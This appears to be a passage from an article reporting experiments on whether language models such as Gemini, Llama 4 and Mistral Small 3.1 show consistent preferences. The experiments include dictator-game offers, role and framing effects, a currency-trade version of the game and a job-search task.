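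In one case, Gemini overreacted to the context. When the prompt also included three past choices in which the business traveller had taken the more expensive room, the fitted formula gave price a positive weight, so Gemini seemed to favour a higher price for its own sake. Those choices were evidence that the user would pay for comfort, but hardly evidence that they wanted to pay more for the same room.

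Cook and colleagues looked for stable preferences in a different kind of choice, a version of the dictator game in which a model decides what share of a pot of money to offer another player. If the other player refuses, the model's side keeps everything, so a purely selfish player should offer nothing. They tested open models, most of which offered close to half.

The share that models offered hardly changed with the size of the pot, which Cook and colleagues treat as evidence of consistent preferences. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the question asks for a proportion and a model can answer "half" for any amount. Some models also referred to research on similar games when explaining their offers, so those offers may have been based on findings about typical human behaviour.

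Changing the model's role had a much larger effect. Llama 4 Scout recommended an offer of about 1% when it was advising the player, but offered about 46% when it was the player. That difference may be reasonable, since an adviser shouldn't be generous with a client's money. A result for Mistral Small 3.1 is harder to justify, because the model had the same role and payoffs in both versions of the prompt. It offered about 16% when the prompt described a pot to be divided "between us", and about 44% when the prompt described two players and told the model to act as one of them.

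Cook and colleagues then rewrote the game as a currency trade, in which a trader can offer a buyer a discount but gets the full market price if the buyer refuses. The payoffs had the same structure, but both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. This shows that a preference for equal splits doesn't carry over to every problem with the same mathematics, and it isn't clear that it should. Most people who would share a windfall with a stranger wouldn't sell a stranger currency at a discount for no reason, and few would call that inconsistent.

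In another of their experiments, the models made choices that are harder to defend. They played an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and a new job offer each day. A worker who accepts an offer earns that wage permanently, and the stated goal is to maximise lifetime income. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit. Turning down every offer would have paid more each day, so no degree of patience can explain those choices.
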